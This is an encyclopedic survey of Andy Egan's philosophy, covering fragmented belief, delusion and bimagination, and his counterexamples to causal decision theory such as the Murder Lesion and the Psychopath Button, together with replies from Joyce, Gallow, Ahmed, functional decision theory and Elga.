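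A friend of Egan's from graduate school supplied another case. The power went out during a thunderstorm while the friend was watching a film, so the friend decided to go upstairs and check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

On the simplest fragmented model, a person has several belief states instead of one, each with a description of when it guides the person's behavior. This description has to cover the task as well as the situation. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker in which a student plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. One belief state seems to guide his moves and another his advice, at the same moment. The model also needs a rule for which states change when new evidence arrives. If every piece of evidence updated all of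 them, they would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone became fragmented.

If we may add a new belief state for each thing a person does, such a model can fit any behaviour, but only by redescribing it. Egan calls this an urgent problem and leaves it open. One remedy is to require the fragments to match how the mind stores information. Another is to limit how finely we may divide up situations when we interpret someone.

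Egan's own evidence consists mostly of familiar anecdotes, though he also cites experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was no good. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023) provide some more direct support. In *Fragmented and conflicted*, they challenged the assumption that ordinary people share a single, coherent conception of how vision works. Their findings fit recent accounts of fragmented belief, but they don't rule out other explanations.

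In his 2008 paper, Egan argued that fragmentation can even be an advantage, because it limits the damage when some of our ways of forming beliefs are faulty. If you can't stop yourself forming bad beliefs, it helps to keep them apart from the others, so that you draw fewer conclusions from them and act on them less. Someone whose evidence supports P is better off split between believing P and suspending judgement than wholeheartedly believing that P is false.

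The limit on self-doubt assumes that the woman at the station has a single credence about the river. If she has two belief states, each can be coherent, and in the reflective one she can regard the other as an anti-expert, just as Professor X regarded Professor Z. But she still needs to decide which way to walk, and standard decision theories give each person only one set of credences. Egan notes that philosophers have hardly begun to work out how fragmented beliefs make an action rational.

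### Delusion and imagination

Delusions are a more extreme case of beliefs that guide only some behaviour. People with the Capgras delusion say that someone close to them, often a spouse, has been replaced by an identical-looking impostor. Some become hostile to the supposed impostor, but many never go looking for the missing person. In "Imagination, Delusion, and Self-Deception" (2008), Egan suggested that some delusions may lie between believing and imagining, in a state he called "bimagination".

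His 2013 chapter with Martin Davies, which followed their project in Canberra, applies Bayesian inference and compartmentalisation to delusions. It starts from the theory that a delusion needs two factors, one that prompts the strange idea and another that leads the patient to accept and keep it. In Capgras cases, the first may be damage that removes the usual emotional response to a familiar face. A Bayesian calculation shows why this damage might not be enough to produce the delusion. Suppose the patient initially puts the odds that the person is an impostor at one in a million, and the missing response is 100 times more likely if the person is one. The odds rise only to one in 10,000. But if the patient's knowledge that impostors are rare is in a separate compartment, the patient may accept the idea before that knowledge can count against it.

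Such patients show that someone can sincerely insist that something is true while often failing to act on it. We can't tell from their behaviour whether they have a walled-off belief, a state between belief and imagination, or no belief of that kind. We also can't assume that healthy minds are divided in the same way, because brain damage may create divisions as well as reveal existing ones.

Egan's work with Tyler Doggett on imagination also starts from behaviour that ordinary beliefs and desires don't seem to explain. In "Wanting Things You Don't Want" (2007), they describe someone pretending to rob a bank, who points a finger like a gun and demands money. The player doesn't believe this is a robbery and doesn't want to rob anyone. Doggett and Egan argue that imagining the robbery can't explain the player's actions on its own, just as a belief can't explain an action without a desire, so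 there must also be an imaginative counterpart of desire. The same state could explain why someone watching a gangster series hopes that a murderer will escape from the police. An obvious objection is that ordinary desires explain both cases, since the player wants to behave as a robber would and the viewer wants the story to turn out a certain way. This works well for a player who is deliberately performing. It is less convincing for a child so absorbed in a game that she doesn't seem to be thinking about how a robber would behave, though it is hard for an observer to tell which kind of desire is moving her.

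## The case against causal decision theory: evidence from imagined choices

A decision theory is an account of which acts are rational given a person's credences and values. The two that philosophers discuss most are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Philosophers often test them by imagining odd choices and asking what a sensible person would do. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) wrote that such cases had converted him to CDT, then used further cases to argue that CDT fails too. The final version was published in *The Philosophical Review* in 2007.

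### How the two theories value an act

EDT is the rule of choosing the act you would be happiest to learn you had done. Under CDT, you choose by what you expect each act to cause. To state them exactly, Egan borrowed Lewis's notion of a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. A lost driver at a fork, for example, gives some credence to "the left road would get me home and the right one wouldn't" and some to the reverse. If each K is a dependency hypothesis, the value of an act A is:

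EDT: V(A) = Σ c(K|A) · v(KA)

CDT: V(A) = Σ c(K) · v(KA)

Here v(KA) is how good it would be to do A if K were true, and Σ means adding up the results for every K. The formulas differ only in that EDT uses c(K|A), your credence in K supposing you do A, while CDT uses c(K), your credence in K without that supposition.

The difference matters when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. In a standard example, the Smoking Lesion, Susan knows that smokers get more lung cancer only because a condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer −100, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. EDT values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining at −20, so it recommends abstaining, although abstaining wouldn't protect her. On CDT, if her overall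 credence in cancer is q, smoking is worth 10 − 100q and abstaining −100q, so smoking is better by 10 whatever q is. Egan thought that Susan should clearly smoke, and he agreed with Lewis that EDT encourages people to manage the news instead of improving their situation.

### The murderer and the button

In Egan's first counterexample, the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she hits him, but very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. Mary has practised, her gun is reliable and Alfred is a large, slow target, so she thinks she would probably hit him. But she knows that a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, and most of them miss.

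Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. Suppose Mary's credence that a shot would hit is 0.8, but falls to 0.2 if she supposes that she will shoot. (This is coherent as long as she thinks it at most 25% likely that she will shoot.) CDT uses the first figure, so shooting is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −10) = +6, which beats 0. Shooting is worth (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × −10) = −6 if we use the second figure. CDT therefore recommends shooting, even though Mary would expect to miss if she supposed that she would shoot. Egan thought shooting would be irrational.

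Egan argued that CDT fails in Mary's case for the same reason it works in Susan's, which is that it ignores what an act indicates about the person choosing it. Ignoring what smoking indicates about Susan's health seems right, since smoking is the better choice for her whether or not she has the condition. But CDT also ignores what shooting indicates about Mary's aim, even though whether shooting is the better choice for her depends on her aim.

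David Braddon-Mitchell suggested the other main case, the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −100 and leaving things alone is worth 0. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.02, pressing is worth (0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 100) = 7.8 under CDT. If supposing that he presses raises that credence to 0.9, pressing is worth (0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 100) = −89 on the raised credence.

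Egan said that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, but that nearly everyone thinks Paul shouldn't press the button. He believed that both cases refute CDT, though either one would be enough.

Egan also gave starker examples. Suppose you have a time machine and want to save a document that burned in the library of Alexandria. You could sneak it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. With enough planning and able accomplices, you might be confident that trying to prevent the fire would succeed. Yet you know the fire happened, so any attempt to prevent it must fail. Or suppose an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. You should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs. Egan argued that CDT can recommend the doomed plan in such cases, because it uses your credences about what each act would cause without adjusting them for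 the act. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow replies that knowing the future raises no new problem for CDT: some of the supposed problems are not problems, some are old ones in a new form, and others are problems for theories of counterfactuals.

### Ratifiable acts as a repair

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once you suppose you have decided on it. Pressing the button isn't ratifiable, because once Paul supposes he has decided to press, he expects to die. Perhaps CDT only needs an extra rule against unratifiable acts.

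But refraining isn't ratifiable either. If Paul supposes he has decided not to press the button, he becomes surer that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing looks safe and worthwhile. The extra rule would therefore forbid both of his options. A weaker version, lexical ratificationism, ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one and compares expected values only within each group. According to the blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a summary of the published paper, Egan considered this version and rejected it.

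Egan discusses a case from Anil Gupta that shows what is wrong with requiring a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that you would still approve of it once you had made it. You can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or smoke nothing. People inclined to choose cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and people inclined to choose cigarettes would be slightly better off with cigars, but both groups would be much worse off with nothing. People inclined to abstain are slightly better off abstaining. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable act. But if you have a strong urge to smoke, you are almost certainly one of the people for whom abstaining would be terrible, and it would be foolish to abstain just because that choice is ratifiable.

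Egan had no replacement for CDT. "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place," he wrote in the introduction.

### Joyce's defence

Joyce (2011), a former colleague of Egan's at Michigan, thought CDT needed no replacement. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, he argued that Egan had applied CDT too early. A blackjack player who hasn't looked at her face-down card can work out the odds of going over 21, but it would be silly to act on them when she could look at the card for free. Joyce thinks you should likewise act on your credences only once they reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause, including which act you find yourself favouring.

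In his version of the Murder Lesion, 20% of people have the lesion. Eight in ten of them can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten of the others can, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. At the start, your credence that you have the lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2.

When you notice that shooting looks better, you become more inclined to shoot. This inclination is evidence that you have the lesion, so your credence q that you have it rises, and the value of shooting, which is 10(1 − q) − 30q, or 10 − 40q, falls. You lean towards shooting while q is below 0.25, which raises q, and away from shooting while q is above 0.25, which lowers it. You settle at q = 0.25, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0. If shooting is still as strong a sign of the lesion as it was at the start, you will then think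 you are about 32% likely to shoot.

Joyce concluded that you may shoot, refrain or toss a coin. You will regret either shooting or refraining as soon as you commit to it, but he didn't think this ruled either out, because you can't yet tell whether the regret will be warranted. There is a 25% chance that you would lose 30 by shooting and a 75% chance that you would miss out on gaining 10 by refraining, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way.

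Schwarz defends CDT in a similar way. He holds that a rational agent facing the button should become undecided about pressing it and unsure whether she is a psychopath. This answers the charge that CDT requires pressing, but Paul must still either press or not. On the figures above, his deliberation would settle where his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, or about 0.09. If Joyce is right, Paul may then press. Anyone who thinks pressing is plainly irrational still has an objection to CDT, though a weaker one than Egan's.

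Joyce accepted this kind of result even in extreme cases, such as one where shooting would make you more than 99.9% sure that you had the lesion. He pointed out that nearly everyone who refrains in such a case passes up an excellent chance to kill Alfred, even though shooting may seem absurd. He also suspected that people find it hard to see a real choice when the lesion so nearly fixes what you do.

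### How far to trust the intuitions

Egan asked readers to set their theories aside, imagine themselves as Mary or Paul, and consider what they would do. He didn't survey anyone about these cases. Joyce doubted that readers' answers are worth much as evidence. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes about choices, and that these mistakes often persist after reflection. For instance, people keep spending on failing projects because of what they have already spent, and they reverse their preferences when the same options are described differently.

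Joyce suggested that a bias towards leaving things as they are might explain the reaction to Mary. To illustrate this, he redescribed the case so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Refraining now means letting them die (−10), hitting him saves them (0), and missing means they die and life becomes terrible for everyone (−40). The differences between the outcomes are the same as before, but Joyce reported that at least some people are no longer comfortable refraining. Because the reaction changes with the wording, it shouldn't be given much weight.

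Egan also appealed to the principle that it is irrational to choose the option you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. But this principle counts against refraining too. If Mary supposes that she will refrain, she is at least 80% confident that a shot would have hit, so she expects refraining to leave her at least 6 worse off than shooting would. If she supposes that she will shoot, she expects shooting to leave her 6 worse off than refraining would, so the principle gives her no reason to prefer refraining.

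If Paul supposes that he will press, by contrast, he expects to be 89 worse off than if he left the button alone. If he supposes that he will refrain, he expects to miss a gain of at most 10. This difference may be why intuitions about the button are firmer. It gives them some support beyond a dislike of risk, but it doesn't prove that they are right, since leaving the button alone also keeps things as they are.

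Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, turns a comparison of this kind into a theory. He agrees with CDT that you should ignore what your act indicates about how good things already are, but he thinks you should consider what it indicates about how much good the act itself would do. With two options, you work out how much better or worse each would be than the other if you chose it, and prefer the one with the better result. His theory therefore recommends not pressing the button. In Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion it favours refraining, because shooting would seem about 17 units worse than refraining if you shot, while refraining would seem about 8 units worse than shooting if you refrained. For Mary it slightly favours shooting, so it doesn't match all of Egan's verdicts.

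The theory has its own drawbacks, which Gallow acknowledges. In some unusual choices, it recommends an act that would do less good than some alternative no matter how the world turned out. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, also found Egan's counterexamples compelling and built a new theory as close to CDT as he could.

### Do the cases add anything to Newcomb's problem?

Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take just that box. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets you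 $1,000 more whatever it contains. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually leave with a million.

Taking both boxes and pressing the button are both bad signs about situations they don't cause. Someone who isn't troubled by the first bad sign needs a reason to worry about the second. The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that Paul shouldn't press the button, and who accepts that the two cases are parallel, should conclude that taking both boxes is irrational too.

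But the cases differ in a way that matters to Joyce's defence. Taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor did, so CDT recommends it whatever your credence about the prediction. In Paul's case, CDT's recommendation depends on his credence that he is a psychopath, because pressing is better only if he isn't one. So you can consistently take both boxes and think that Egan found a new problem. His cases show that a causal decision theorist has to decide which credences to use, a question they can avoid in Newcomb's problem.

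### Functional decision theory

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue that CDT goes wrong by counting only causal dependence. They propose functional decision theory (FDT), on which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If Newcomb's predictor worked out what your procedure would do, her prediction depends on its output, just as the answers on two calculators depend on the same sum. FDT therefore recommends taking one box. But in the Smoking Lesion, Susan's health doesn't depend on how she reasons, so FDT can agree with CDT that she should smoke.

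These authors made the connection between Egan's cases and AI research. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and the institute supported the research. Egan's own list of papers includes none on AI.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* favors a reading of the Psychopath Button on which a psychopath is someone disposed to act in certain ways, and your decision procedure determines those dispositions. If your procedure led you to press, you would be a psychopath, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends not pressing. A later draft of the paper grants that people may be born psychopaths or not, and that pressing can't cause the condition. It holds that whether you are a psychopath still depends on your decision in the way that a prediction does.

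The Murder Lesion looked like a counterexample to Soares and Levinstein's theory, FDT, because a lesion doesn't contain or predict anyone's decision procedure. If you simply substitute FDT for CDT, it seems to give the same answer. That would be a problem for them, because they think CDT gets the case wrong by neglecting these other dependencies. They calculate that if the link between shooting and the lesion is near-perfect, an agent who shoots a quarter of the time will average −7.5, while one who never shoots is sure of 0.

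They answer that the case leaves out how the lesion affects what people do. FDT is a fixed mathematical function, so the lesion can't change its output for a given input. The lesion can only make someone more likely to ignore that output. In one version, people have built-in tendencies to shoot or refrain that take over with probability y, and the lesion affects which tendency they have. FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining cases, where the chance of having the lesion is still 20%. With Joyce's payoffs, recommending a shot adds 2(1 − y) on average, or 1 if the tendencies take over half the time, so FDT recommends shooting. Shooters may still do worse than others on average, but only because of people whose tendencies took over.

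In this version, deciding to shoot is no longer evidence that you have the lesion, and that evidence was what made Mary's choice hard. Joyce also thinks you should shoot if your deliberation tells you nothing about the lesion. The authors acknowledge that the answer might change if the details were filled in differently. They also note that one could treat the button in the same way, with psychopathy bypassing a person's reasoning. FDT's verdict on Egan's firmest case therefore depends on what psychopathy is, since on this reading FDT would recommend pressing to someone who, like Paul, began with a low enough credence that he was a psychopath.

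FDT also lacks a finished theory of what would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Soares and Levinstein think the answer is clear enough in the cases they discuss, but they admit that FDT needs a general account.

### Determinism and the recent debate

Philosophers still disagree about whether Egan's cases refute CDT, require revising it, or only show how to apply it. Egan's former co-author Adam Elga raises a newer challenge in "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2022), which builds on Ahmed's work about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

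Elga considers two choices. In one, someone asks you whether a certain deterministic theory is true. You are confident that it is and care only about speaking the truth, so you should surely say yes. The other resembles Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist will want to take both boxes. Elga proved that no theory can require both answers if it evaluates each act by how good things would be if you did it. If determinism is true, you could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. If you suppose that the past would have been different, the predictor's past decision may change with your choice, which favours taking one box. If you suppose that the laws would have been different, the theory you are confident in may turn out false just because you endorsed it.

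In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (*Noûs*, 2024), Fusco rejects an assumption of the proof about what kind of supposing a causal decision theorist must do in these two choices. She points out that laws act as predictors of what you will do. Her reply also relies on decision dependence, in which the values CDT gives your options change as you become more confident about which one you will choose. Decision dependence also makes Mary's and Paul's choices unstable.
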